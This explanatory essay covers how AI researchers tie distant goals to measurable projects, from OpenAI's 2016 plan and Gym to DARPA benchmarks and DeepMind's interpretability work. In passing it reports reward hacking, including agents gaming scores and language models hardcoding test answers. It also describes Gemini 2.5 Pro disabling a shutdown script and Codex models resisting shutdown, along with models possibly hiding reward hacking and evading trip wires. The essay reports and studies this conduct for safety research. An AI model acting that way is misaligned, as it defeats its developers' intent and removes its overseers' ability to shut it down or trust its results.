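# Using measurable short-term projects to pursue long-term AI research goals

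## What the practice is, and an early example

Organisations that do artificial intelligence (AI) research often state a goal that is years away, such as building a machine with general intelligence, or a system that is more capable than people but still safe to use. No experiment available today can show whether anyone has reached such a goal, or how far away it is. From month to month, though, researchers work on much smaller projects, such as getting an AI system to play one video game or a robot hand to turn one object. They decide beforehand what will count as success, and expect that achieving it will also make progress toward the long-term goal.

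A *long-term goal* is an outcome years away that nobody can test directly today. A *measurable project* is a bounded piece of research whose success depends on a score or test that the researchers state in advance. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare methods. A *proxy task* is one that researchers can score today and use to track progress towards a goal they cannot score.

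Many benchmarks are also proxy tasks, since "benchmark" describes how a test is built and "proxy task" describes how it is used. A set of chess positions with a scoring rule is a benchmark for anyone who wants a better chess program. It also becomes a proxy task when a researcher treats rising scores as evidence about machine reasoning in general, a further claim that chess scores cannot settle.

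Some goals have no candidate measure of progress. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), a notebook compiled at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, distinguishes problems, metrics and measurements. A problem is the ability to learn some important category of task; a metric is one way of measuring progress on a problem, usually with a test dataset; a measurement is one system's score on a metric at a particular time. The notebook had several metrics for image classification but none for "safe exploration", the problem of how a system can learn that an action is catastrophic without ever taking it. Researchers have to devise a metric for a problem like that before they can run a measurable project on it.

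The work runs in a loop. Researchers choose a project they believe bears on the long-term goal, attach a score to it, build a system, and use the result to revise the project. If the best systems all score near the top, the benchmark no longer separates them (researchers call this saturation), and the task has to get harder. If the score turns out to measure the wrong thing, researchers need to replace it. Sometimes it makes more sense to drop the line of work. The score only measures how well a system does on the project, so researchers rely on judgement to choose the project and to decide what to do after each result.

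### OpenAI's technical goals of June 2016

OpenAI, then a research laboratory about six months old, published a plan of this kind on 20 June 2016, signed by Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk (OpenAI, 2016). The long-term goal was the organisation's mission, to build safe AI and spread its benefits as widely and evenly as possible. The plan set four technical goals under that mission, the first of which was to create a way to measure progress.

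The founders conceded that a metric for intelligence is tricky to define, but wrote that they needed one to measure their progress and focus their research. They planned to measure "how well an agent can achieve its user's intended goal" across many different environments, including games, robotics and language tasks. An agent here is any program or robot that observes its surroundings and acts on them, and an environment is a task in software form, such as a game or a simulated robot, that responds to the agent's actions. All the environments were to share one format for observations and actions, so that a single agent could attempt every one of them. The founders called this a "living metric" because OpenAI expected to keep changing its implementation.

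OpenAI planned to take the environments from a toolkit it had already released. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) describes a collection of benchmark tasks with a common interface, and a website where users could post their results on scoreboards. The first release included Atari games, Go on a 9×9 board against an existing Go program, simulated robots, and exercises such as adding multi-digit numbers or reversing a sequence. It was narrower than the metric OpenAI had in mind because the robots were only simulated and none of the tasks resembled a conversation.

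When a metric changes, scores from before and after the change are not comparable. Brockman and colleagues addressed this for individual tasks by giving each environment a version number and raising it whenever the task changed, so a pole-balancing task released as CartPole-v0 would become CartPole-v1. The collection could grow while each version in it stayed fixed. Version numbers do not settle how to compare an agent's overall standing from one year to the next if the mix of tasks has changed.

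Goals 2 to 4 were projects.

- **A household robot.** OpenAI wanted an off-the-shelf robot, made by some other company, to do basic housework. Techniques for specific chores already existed. The bet was that learning algorithms could become reliable enough to produce a general-purpose robot.
- **A language agent.** This agent was to carry out a complex task that a person described in words, and to ask for clarification when the description was ambiguous. OpenAI saw promising methods in 2016 for answering questions, parsing sentences and translating, and none for holding a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions.
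- **One agent for many games.** A single agent was to be able to solve any game in the initial version of the metric. OpenAI described games as very diverse virtual "mini-worlds", and credited the laboratory DeepMind with the pioneering work.

These projects were not equally measurable. A video game usually comes with a score, and the games project had a fairly definite endpoint, which was success at every game in the initial metric. "Basic housework" has no score until somebody decides which chores count, in whose house, and how much damage is acceptable. OpenAI gave no pass mark or date for any of the three. By the definition above, the games project was close to being a measurable project when the plan was published, while the other two were medium-term goals that still needed breaking down. The plan is a good example partly because it shows goals only partly turned into measurable projects.

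OpenAI said it wanted to solve the tasks, but mainly to develop general learning algorithms in the process, which it expected to produce agents that did better on the living metric. It chose each project for its potential to improve that metric significantly. It also argued that the projects and its more basic research had "shared cores", so progress on one would probably help the others, but its statement included no evidence for this prediction.

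Alongside the projects, OpenAI kept what it called a significant fraction of its research capacity for fundamental research that was not tied to a specific task. It did not give a figure. This research was meant to explore new ideas, especially ones that did not fit the founders' current view of the field, because, they wrote, "our current ideas will not be enough to achieve our long-term goal."

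The games project shows the whole loop. The goal is the mission, the project is an agent for many games, and the score is performance on the games included in the metric. Training agents would produce the results. OpenAI left room for revision, saying that the details might change as it gathered data and that it expected to add projects over time. Its later and better-known work on the video game Dota 2 and on a robot hand continued the interest in games and robots, but with much more specific tasks.

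### A robot paid by the piece

Much of this work relied on *reinforcement learning*, which means training a system by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. For example, imagine a cleaning robot that works in a world of two floor squares, each with one piece of dirt. At every step, the robot observes which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It can then suck up dirt, move to the other square, drop a piece of dirt from its bin onto the floor, or do nothing.

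The *reward function* is the rule that turns what the robot does into the number that training increases. Here the rule is one point for each piece of dirt collected. The *policy* is the learned rule by which the robot chooses its next action from what it has observed. A very simple policy would be "if this square is dirty, suck; otherwise move". Nobody tells the robot which actions are right. It starts out acting more or less at random, the training software records which actions led to reward, and it adjusts the policy so that those actions become more likely. Over a run of $T$ steps with rewards $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_T$, training tries to raise the expected value of the total

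$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T .$$

In a run of 1,000 steps, the tidy policy cleans both squares and then has no dirt left to collect, so it earns 2 points. The dumping policy stays on the first square and alternates between sucking up the dirt and dropping it, so it earns a point every other step, for a total of 500. Training that works well will find the dumping policy, or something like it, because it scores higher under the rule.

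The trick is an old example from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. A vacuum cleaner scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift can maximise its score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Russell and Norvig suggest rewarding the state of the floor instead, for instance with one point for each clean square at each time step. In the two-square world, that change reverses the ranking.

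| Policy | One point per piece collected | One point per clean square per step |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 2 | 1,998 |
| Dumping | 500 | 500 |

Russell and Norvig conclude from the case that, as a general rule, a measure should be based on what you want to be true of the environment rather than how you think the agent should behave. "Pieces collected" measures an activity that normally goes with a clean floor, but the robot can do this without the floor ever staying clean.

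*Reward hacking* is scoring well under the reward function or test without doing what its designers intended, as the dumping policy does. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. DeepMind (2020) calls the same behaviour *specification gaming* and compares it to a student who copies homework answers without learning anything.

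*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people or systems optimise for it. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a designer who notices that a cleaning robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot may then pour the bleach down the drain.

OpenAI's living metric was supposed to measure whether an agent achieves its user's *intended* goal. A Gym environment returns an observation and a reward, and a programmed rule determines the reward. Performance in Gym meant the average reward per run after training, so researchers could use the same reward to train the agent and to grade it. When the rule differs from what the user intended, as it does for the robot rewarded by the piece, the score measures how well the agent satisfies the rule.

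### What a project can deliver

A measurable project can deliver a solved task, a reusable method, knowledge of what fails, or some combination of these. Each result needs its own kind of evidence.

A solved task is the easiest result to check. If OpenAI's household robot had learned to clear a table reliably, a test would have shown it, and the robot would have been useful even if nobody learned anything about intelligence from building it.

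A reusable method is a way of training or building systems that also works elsewhere. For example, the procedure that taught the robot to clear tables might also teach it to fold laundry, or teach another agent to play a game. Researchers call this *transfer*, a term that covers skills as well as methods and includes the move from a simulation to a real robot. Eckersley and Nasser describe transfer learning as applying relevant knowledge from one setting to a new, slightly different one. Even a high score on the original task cannot establish transfer without a test on a second task. Eckersley and Nasser's test for the most general case was to solve every other solved problem in their notebook with a single system, and they marked it as unsolved.

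Brockman and colleagues saw two ways to get a good score without a good method. First, a team can raise an agent's final performance by using more computation, so final scores may reflect computing budgets more than methods. They therefore also put weight on how quickly an agent learns. A simple way to measure this is to count the practice runs an agent needs to pass some threshold, such as 90% of the best performance that a very heavily trained agent can manage. Second, a researcher can adjust an algorithm's settings until it does well on one particular game and nowhere else. The organisers of a contest to label photographs can guard against this kind of tuning by hiding the correct answers, but Gym had no hidden test set, because running everyone's code on unseen environments would have taken too much computation. Brockman and colleagues instead asked users to supply a write-up and the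 source code, so that others could reproduce the result and judge whether it came from such tuning, which the score alone would not show.

Knowledge of what fails is the easiest output to overlook, because it can come from a project that missed its target or from one that produced an excellent score. In a post on faulty reward functions, OpenAI describes adding a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, to an internal benchmark for racing games. The researchers assumed that a player's score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the targets were laid out so that a player could score highly without finishing. OpenAI gained a specific, reproducible example of a faulty reward function that had looked reasonable to the people who chose it.

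## Why researchers tie distant goals to projects they can measure

The boat race was easy to run and diagnose, since anyone watching could see that the boat never finished. In 2017 nobody could watch for failures in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's, because nobody had built one. Dario Amodei, who worked on safety at OpenAI, still thought small experiments like the boat race were the right way to prepare for AGI. Wiblin (2017) asked him why in a podcast interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. Amodei's answers can be arranged into an argument with four premises.

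1. Nobody can test the distant system yet. As Amodei put it, "You can't really research AGI now because we can't build an AGI."
2. People who reason at length about a topic without ever testing their conclusions can easily go wrong and not notice.
3. Some problems in today's systems are the same in kind as problems that much more powerful systems would have.
4. Work on today's version of a problem gives researchers feedback, and they can update their methods as systems improve.

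Amodei concluded that researchers should build a "short term bridge" to the distant topic by finding something conceptually similar that they can test now. He wanted to connect short-term and long-term safety, which other people talked about as separate subjects that competed for effort. He compared this to reinforcement learning, where the same general approach covers an agent crossing a grid and an agent playing Go.

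His worry about untested reasoning came partly from reading earlier work on AI safety. He found it very abstract, full of incentives and utility functions (rules that give every outcome a number for how desirable it is), with many assumptions that nobody discussed. He was suspicious of any work without an empirical feedback loop, "because I think it's really easy for people to fool themselves."

Experiments aren't the only protection against this, since a mathematician can check a colleague's proof without running one. But a proof about an idealised agent applies only to a real system that meets the proof's assumptions, and in 2017 nobody could check whether AGI would meet them. Amodei still expected formal methods to become more productive once researchers understood how they fit with the systems people were building.

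### One problem at two scales

Amodei's main example was *distributional shift*, which happens when the conditions a system is used in differ from those it trained on. He had seen it in speech recognition, where a system trained on 10,000 hours of American-accented speech could transcribe Americans very well but do terribly with British or Indian speakers. Google's photo-captioning system made a much more offensive error. It had learned mostly from pictures of white people, and it labelled a Black user's photo of themselves as a gorilla. The system also gave Google no warning that the photo was outside what it could label reliably.

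For the distant version, Amodei imagined an AGI that learns in a simulation and then starts work in the real world, where many things are different. It might accidentally break many of them. In both versions, a system learns from one set of situations and acts in another, but the AGI can do far more damage.

Amodei and colleagues had described the problem formally a year earlier. A system learns from inputs drawn from one distribution, $p_0$, then receives inputs drawn from another, $p^*$. They wanted it to perform well on $p^*$ most of the time, and to detect when it was performing badly so that it could act cautiously or ask a person.

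Suppose, with invented numbers, that a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for American speakers and 40% wrong for Indian speakers. If 95% of the test recordings are American and 5% are Indian, its measured error is

$$0.95 \times 5\% + 0.05 \times 40\% = 6.75\%.$$

A company then installs it in a call centre where 80% of callers are Indian, and the error rises to $0.20 \times 5\% + 0.80 \times 40\% = 33\%$.

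The developers could have predicted this with *importance weighting*, counting each test recording $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$ times. Each Indian recording gets a weight of $0.80/0.05 = 16$ and each American one a weight of about 0.21, and the weighted average is 33%. The method assumes that the same sounds have the same correct transcript in both places, or $p_0(y|x) = p^*(y|x)$, and Amodei and colleagues point out that developers cannot test this assumption. The two distributions must also overlap. If the test set had no Indian speakers, the weight would be 0.80 divided by zero, and there would be no recordings to apply it to.

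An AGI leaving its simulation would be close to that extreme, so I̶

mportance weighting is a poor candidate for a method that will last. The ability to notice unfamiliar conditions looks more promising. Amodei and colleagues thought that a system might still estimate that its error was large even when the new inputs looked nothing like the old ones and it had no hope of answering correctly.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset, then testing whether it was well calibrated on noisy and accented speech. A well-calibrated recogniser is right about as often as its confidence implies, for example about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Researchers could measure this in 2016, and recognisers of the time usually did badly because they were overconfident in their wrong transcriptions.

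Amodei also hoped to study the shift in agents that act. OpenAI's Universe software connected agents to browser games, and he wanted to train an agent on one racing game and see how it misbehaved in another. But the copies of an agent ran out of sync, which caused problems for the learning algorithms, and by mid-2017 OpenAI was moving to a more synchronous design. OpenAI did get quick feedback from the project, but mostly about Universe itself.

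### Five problems, each with a first experiment

Amodei told Wiblin that machine learning researchers mostly thought AI safety was about machines that malevolently attack their creators. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and colleagues published in 2016, was instead about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. A designer may choose the wrong objective, or know the right one but find it impractical to check often. Even with the right objective, the system may do harm while it learns or because it learned from the wrong data.

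The paper divides these failures into five problems, illustrates each with an office-cleaning robot, and suggests experiments.

| Problem | What the robot might do | A first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that route is faster | Have an agent move a block past vases that nobody has told it to avoid |
| Reward hacking | Cover a mess so that it can't see it | Give an agent a way to distort its own perceptions, and see if it still pursues the real objective |
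| Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone, because nobody can check every item | Show an agent its reward in only 10% of practice runs, and compare how fast it learns |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet | Build toy worlds whose catastrophes a clever agent could predict |
| Distributional shift | Use office-cleaning methods on a factory floor | Test a speech recogniser's confidence on unfamiliar speech |

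A natural comparison for the oversight experiment is an agent that sees its reward every time. The experiment can also be made harder in obvious steps that lead from short-term problems to long-term ones. Amodei and colleagues suggested starting with simple control tasks such as balancing a pole, then moving to Atari games, and then to robots whose rewards come directly from a person.

Some details are meant to stop an agent from passing for the wrong reason. In the vase experiment, the obstacles change on every run, so an agent can't memorise a safe path. The exploration worlds need many kinds of catastrophe, since an agent could otherwise learn the quirks of a few.

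"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made proposals but didn't specify what results would count as success. Some proposals, such as the one on safe exploration, were much further from being measurable projects than others. By mid-2017, Amodei and his collaborators had followed up on reward hacking and oversight by training agents on human preferences.

### Why funders wanted a common test

Research funders have to worry about researchers fooling them as well as themselves, and early AI gave them good reason to. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. Other researchers promised to solve translation or object recognition within months or a few years, and never came close. Much of the money came from DARPA, the US defence research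 agency.

Also in 1966, a US committee under John Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed machine translation and recommended spending on realistic, fairly short-range goals. Three years later Pierce criticized speech recognition much more harshly, complaining that researchers spent a lot of time and money on elaborate systems and gained no clear knowledge. DARPA supported some speech research into the mid-1970s and then stopped for about a decade.

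When the funding returned in 1986, a DARPA programme manager called Charles Wayne built the new programme around evaluation. His approach became known as the *common task framework*, and it works like this:

1. The organisers choose a definite task, such as transcribing sentences that people read aloud, and fix the metric.
2. They give every team the same data for building its system.
3. They hold back a test set that the teams have not seen.
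4. Each team runs its system on the test inputs, and a neutral body scores all the results in the same way. In DARPA's programme this was the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
5. The organisers compare the scores, and the teams improve their systems for the next round.

The usual metric for speech recognition is the word error rate,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words the system substitutes, leaves out and inserts, and $N$ is the number of words in the correct transcript. A system that gets one word wrong and drops another in a 20-word sentence has an error rate of 10%.

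Each part of the framework removes an unfair advantage. If teams used different recordings, the winner might just have had clearer speakers. A team that could see the test set could tune its system to those sentences, and a team that scored itself could pick a metric that favored its system.

The withheld test set also has a statistical justification. For a system $f$ and $n$ test examples $(x_i, y_i)$, the measured error is

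$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the system's answer is from the correct one. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make this a good estimate of the system's average error on new examples: the test data are independent of the system, they are independent samples from the same population as the new examples, and there are enough of them.

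Some engineers doubted that measurement would help with a problem they considered hopeless, and some speech researchers felt as if they were back at school. But people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour. Some groups took part without DARPA money because they found it so valuable. The tests also made it easier for DARPA to catch exaggerated claims, and a plot of falling error rates gave it a reason to keep paying. Both are useful even to someone who thinks breakthroughs cannot be planned.

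It's harder to say how much of the later progress came from the framework. The magazine of AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, credits DARPA's quantitative objectives and strong multiyear funding along with the common task method. It also mentions larger datasets and rapidly growing computing power. These factors were all present at the same time, so we can't use the history to separate their effects. The magazine was also introducing an article that Wayne co-wrote.

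Researchers in other fields later adopted the approach. Since 1994, teams have competed in a challenge called CASP to predict protein structures. In 2024, John Jumper and Demis Hassabis received a Nobel Prize for models that, as Freiesleben and Zezulka note, substantially outperformed all previous methods in the challenge.

### Whether today's problems resemble future ones

DARPA could test speech recognition directly, on a sample of the task. Amodei wanted to learn about systems that nobody could sample, so his argument depends much more on the claim that present and future problems share a structure. I think that claim is the argument's weakest premise.

 

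Amodei told Wiblin that the risk of short-term work is that "it doesn't matter or it doesn't generalize." Many of his colleagues at OpenAI doubted that anyone could do concrete safety work yet. When he showed them examples, some were persuaded, but others answered that this was ordinary machine learning with no visible connection to AGI. He responded by writing another paper and trying to draw the connection more clearly. He accepted that future systems might be different enough to make the work irrelevant to safety. This is Amodei's account of people who disagreed with him, and they might have put the objection more strongly.

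Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a helpful way to break the question down. They write an inference from a benchmark as

$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where $M$ is the measurement, $A$ is a set of extra assumptions, and $I$ is the conclusion. Their procedure is to state the conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, look for evidence on both sides, and narrow the conclusion to fit.

A method for making speech recognisers aware of their own uncertainty would also work for a far more capable agent only if both systems fail for the same reason and the method doesn't rely on a weakness that only the simpler system has. Researchers can get some evidence on this by trying the method on very different tasks. Amodei and colleagues said that success across speech, sentiment analysis and computer vision would inspire confidence. Researchers can also repeat the test on each new generation of systems. If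 the method works less well each time, it is less likely to work for the far more capable agent.

There was already some evidence of common causes in 2016. Amodei and colleagues describe an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to produce a timekeeping circuit but instead produced a radio, which picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. They also describe advertising software that shows popular adverts in larger type, so a brief burst of clicks can make an advert permanently dominant. These systems have little in common with each other or with a boat-racing agent, but in each case the formal objective did not match what the designer wanted. That makes it more plausible that the problem is general, although all the systems were weak compared with AGI.

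The same paper gives an example of a solution that might not carry over to more capable agents. A designer could leave a deliberate vulnerability in a system as a "trip wire", and shut the system down if it exploits the vulnerability. A sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire, avoid it, and do less obvious harm elsewhere. The trip wire could therefore pass every test on weak agents but fail on the capable agents that matter most. Amodei also told Wiblin that some problems were almost certainly specific to powerful systems, but that he was much less confident anyone could identify them in advance.

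In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary of a talk with him, Amodei says that safety work should be valuable as machine learning research even to someone who ignores long-term safety. The work is then useful even if the resemblance fails, and it gives researchers a head start if it also helps with AGI.

I find that this works well against the alternative of doing nothing.

 

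This argument is weaker when the alternative is spending the same years on theory. Amodei mentioned people at places like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied very advanced AI in more mathematical and philosophical terms, who thought safety might require solving an incredibly hard mathematical problem. If they were right, starting on the mathematics early would matter a lot, and useful machine learning papers would do little to make up for the delay. Amodei disagreed with them about the mathematics, so the two sides also disagreed about how much would be lost by putting it off.

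Amodei said in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* that companies tend to invest too little in safety and transparency research because it is difficult and its benefits come more in the long run than in the short run. The field also had more promising directions than researchers, so a lot depended on what individual researchers found interesting.

### More to measure by 2025

In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky argues that the situation in AI safety research has changed completely. He had funded this work for years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy before joining the AI company Anthropic. In about 2016, he says, AI systems weren't capable enough to be interesting, so researchers mostly theorised or ended up "torturously creating experiments that might sort of tell you something." Funders had very little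 measurable output to judge by.

By 2025 he saw a large supply of what he calls "well-scoped object-level work", where people have a definite problem and can tell whether they have solved it. He lists 39 projects, such as training a model to be deceptive and then trying to detect the deception, or testing whether a model can pretend to be less capable than it is.

One of Karnofsky's examples is a way to reduce reward hacking. Language models sometimes complete a programming task by writing the expected answers directly into the code. During training, developers tell the model that this is fine and that only technical success counts. For real work, they tell it the opposite. They hope that training then rewards the model for following an instruction and doesn't teach it to do things they don't want. Karnofsky says that this "apparently somewhat works", but gives no figures.

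Karnofsky isn't a neutral judge of how well the field is doing. Anthropic employs him, and his wife is its president and co-founder, so he has a large financial stake in the company. His examples still bear on Amodei's argument. Reward hacking was a problem in simple game-playing agents in 2016, and it carried over to far more capable language models, which did it by default by 2025. The remedy is newer because it needs a model that understands instructions, and the boat-racing agent couldn't use them.

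Karnofsky also warns that a model which appears to hack its reward less often may only have become better at hiding it. He thought researchers could still put limits on this possibility in 2025, because the models were unreliable and not very capable. This becomes harder as models improve, so a drop in detected reward hacking would be less reassuring in a stronger model.

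## How a distant goal is turned into a project with a score

Even with a large supply of well-scoped projects, like the one Karnofsky described, researchers have to work out which ones bear on a distant goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind, describes how one team does this. The team works on mechanistic interpretability, which means explaining a model's behaviour from its internal numbers. It used to aim for a near-complete account of how a network computes its answers, but it dropped that aim, partly because it had spent months improving a score without learning whether the work was useful.

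Put in order, the method has six steps.

1. Name the long-term goal.
2. Find an obstacle on the way to it.
3. Choose a task that shows the obstacle in a system that exists today.
4. Fix the score, and the simplest method that any new method has to beat.
5. Set a time limit.
6. Decide in advance which results would end the project or change it.

### From the goal to a task

The team's long-term goal is for AGI to go well, which is too broad to work on directly. So researchers start with a *theory of change*, an account of how a piece of work would help achieve that goal, and look for a problem they would have to solve along the way. Solving that problem becomes the project's *North Star*, the real goal that the proxy task is meant to track.

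Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model, sometimes uses data with a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove. For instance, a very capable model might notice hints that it is in a training environment. One project's North Star was to control what a model learns despite such a cue. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised, turned this into a task for a current model, in which every training example contains the cue and the researchers have to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. Several of their methods failed, and they tried different datasets. The method that worked removes unwanted concepts from the model's internal activity during training.

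Before starting, the team asks whether success on the task would really make them believe they had made progress on the North Star. If it wouldn't, they need a different task. Bayes' rule makes the question more exact. Let $G$ mean that a method would help with the North Star, and $S$ that it succeeds on the task. Then

$$\frac{P(G \mid S)}{P(\text{not } G \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid G)}{P(S \mid \text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)}.$$

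Suppose a researcher thinks a method has a 50% chance of being useful. If useful methods pass a task 90% of the time and useless ones pass it 80% of the time, a pass raises that chance to only about 53%. If useful methods pass a harder task 70% of the time and useless ones pass it 10% of the time, a pass raises the chance from 50% to about 88%, and a failure lowers it to 25%. The harder task is much more informative, even though a useful method fails it more often.

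Casademunt and Juang's project was *focused*, meaning that they had a proxy task from the beginning. In an *exploratory* project, researchers start in a setting where they expect to find something interesting, follow their curiosity, and look for a task afterwards. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, also supervised by the team, compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from by measuring how much the two models' predictions differed at each word or word fragment. The big differences were mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work.

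The base model was decent at backtracking once it was given the "Wait", so Venhoff and Arcuschin guessed that it had the skill but didn't use it at the right times. They built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model occasionally prompted it to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They chose this test after seeing the pattern, which the team allows. Because the test could still have failed, it is better evidence than another description of the same pattern.

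For the same reason, the team doesn't want researchers to validate an idea only with interpretability claims such as "this feature seems to represent test-taking", which are weak evidence. Changing the model's internal activity and getting the change in behaviour that the idea predicts is more convincing.

### Simple methods and short deadlines

Once there is a task, the team tries the easiest methods first. They can reword the prompt or read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They can also train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, or *steer* the model by adding a fixed vector to that activity. They develop more complicated methods only if these don't work well enough.

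The team followed this advice when it investigated models that resist being shut down. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer and was told that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all. It could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes it did. To find out whether this was a sign of bad intentions or had a harmless explanation, the researchers read the model's chain of thought. They found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, so they ended the investigation.

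This was a good place to stop investigating Gemini, but the explanation may not apply to every model. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

Deadlines matter most in exploratory work, which starts without a score to show that it is going badly. The team aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, and to drop it if nothing suggests that it is. Every few days, the researchers step back and ask what the main idea is. When the time is up, they look for a proxy task, ideally after talking to someone outside the project. If they can't find one but want to carry on, the advice is to set a second and final deadline.

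Two weeks is a target, and the team accepts that some work, such as developing new network architectures, takes longer. Researchers who give up an approach can spend the next two weeks on a different approach to the same problem. But the rule might have ended a successful Anthropic project, whose researchers worked for a month or two before they had a definite task.

### Sparse autoencoders and the wrong score

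The team's main argument for all this comes from its own work on sparse autoencoders. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that re-expresses these activations as a few active features. Its encoder turns a list of activations $x$ into a much longer list $z$, in which almost every entry is zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from the few entries that aren't. Researchers hope that each entry stands for a concept people can recognise, such as a mention of living rooms. In a typical version, training minimises

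$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. With more active features the SAE can reconstruct the activations better, but people find the result harder to read. Researchers therefore compared SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity.

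In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. The team found designs that reduced the error, but Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he still didn't learn much in the first half of 2024.

Nobody knew how useful a lower error was. Zero error would have been an excellent result but was highly unrealistic. If a new design halved the error, the team couldn't say whether researchers could now find a deceptive plan inside a model, or how much further the error had to fall before they could. There was also no list of the concepts a model really uses, so nobody could check the features against it.

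Another common score, the average readability of the features, could also be misleading. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who are on the team, describe an SAE in which most features each respond to one specific pair of words, while a much smaller group does all the reconstruction. The average would be excellent even though the features in that smaller group were unreadable. They recommend also calculating an average that gives more weight to features that are active more often.

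Smith and colleagues then ran a different kind of test. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, SAEs should already make something new possible. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts because they could measure performance objectively, other people cared about the task, and it might suit SAEs. An SAE would do well if it beat a good simple method, or came close while working in a substantially different way.

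The researchers predicted that a probe restricted to a few SAE features would not rely on accidental patterns in its training data, and so would work better on unfamiliar prompts. They had 4,046 training examples and 3,850 examples from different sources. The second set included new *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

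The score was AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

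Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Compared with probes trained on the original activations, their AUROC was 0.0018 lower on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction had left out information that the probes needed mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

The comparison was a little unfair to SAEs, because they had helped the researchers notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and correcting this probably improved the linear probe too. The comparison also covered only one task, which is weak evidence about a general technique.

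In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to five ordinary types of probe improved results on 113 datasets. For each dataset, they picked the probe that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, once with only the ordinary probes to choose from and once with SAE probes added. An SAE probe was chosen for 14 datasets, but average test performance fell slightly. An extra option can lower test performance if it looks best on the validation data but does worse on the test data than the probe it replaced. Ordinary probes also did better overall on eight datasets with changed test conditions, such as a different language.

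In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers say they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" several times. The SAEs' advantage disappeared whenever the researchers looked hard for a strong simple method. They had hoped SAEs would do better, so they had little reason to favor the alternatives.

Smith and colleagues did not think their own result was enough to justify a change of direction. They also considered this larger study and other groups' disappointing attempts to use SAEs to steer models and remove knowledge from them. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both probing studies, so the two are not fully independent. Some results were favourable, including a slight advantage for SAEs in work at Anthropic on detecting biology-related misuse. But Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing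 cases where they beat simple methods. The team cut back its fundamental research on SAEs and kept them as a tool.

Nanda says SAEs are good at suggesting explanations when researchers don't know what is happening inside a model, but they perform worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Reconstruction error couldn't have revealed this difference, because it doesn't depend on what the SAE is used for.

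### How hard the task should be

A linear probe scored 0.999 on the harmful-intent test, so the test could not have shown that SAEs were much better than this simple method. It did, however, disprove the prediction that SAEs would do better on unfamiliar prompts.

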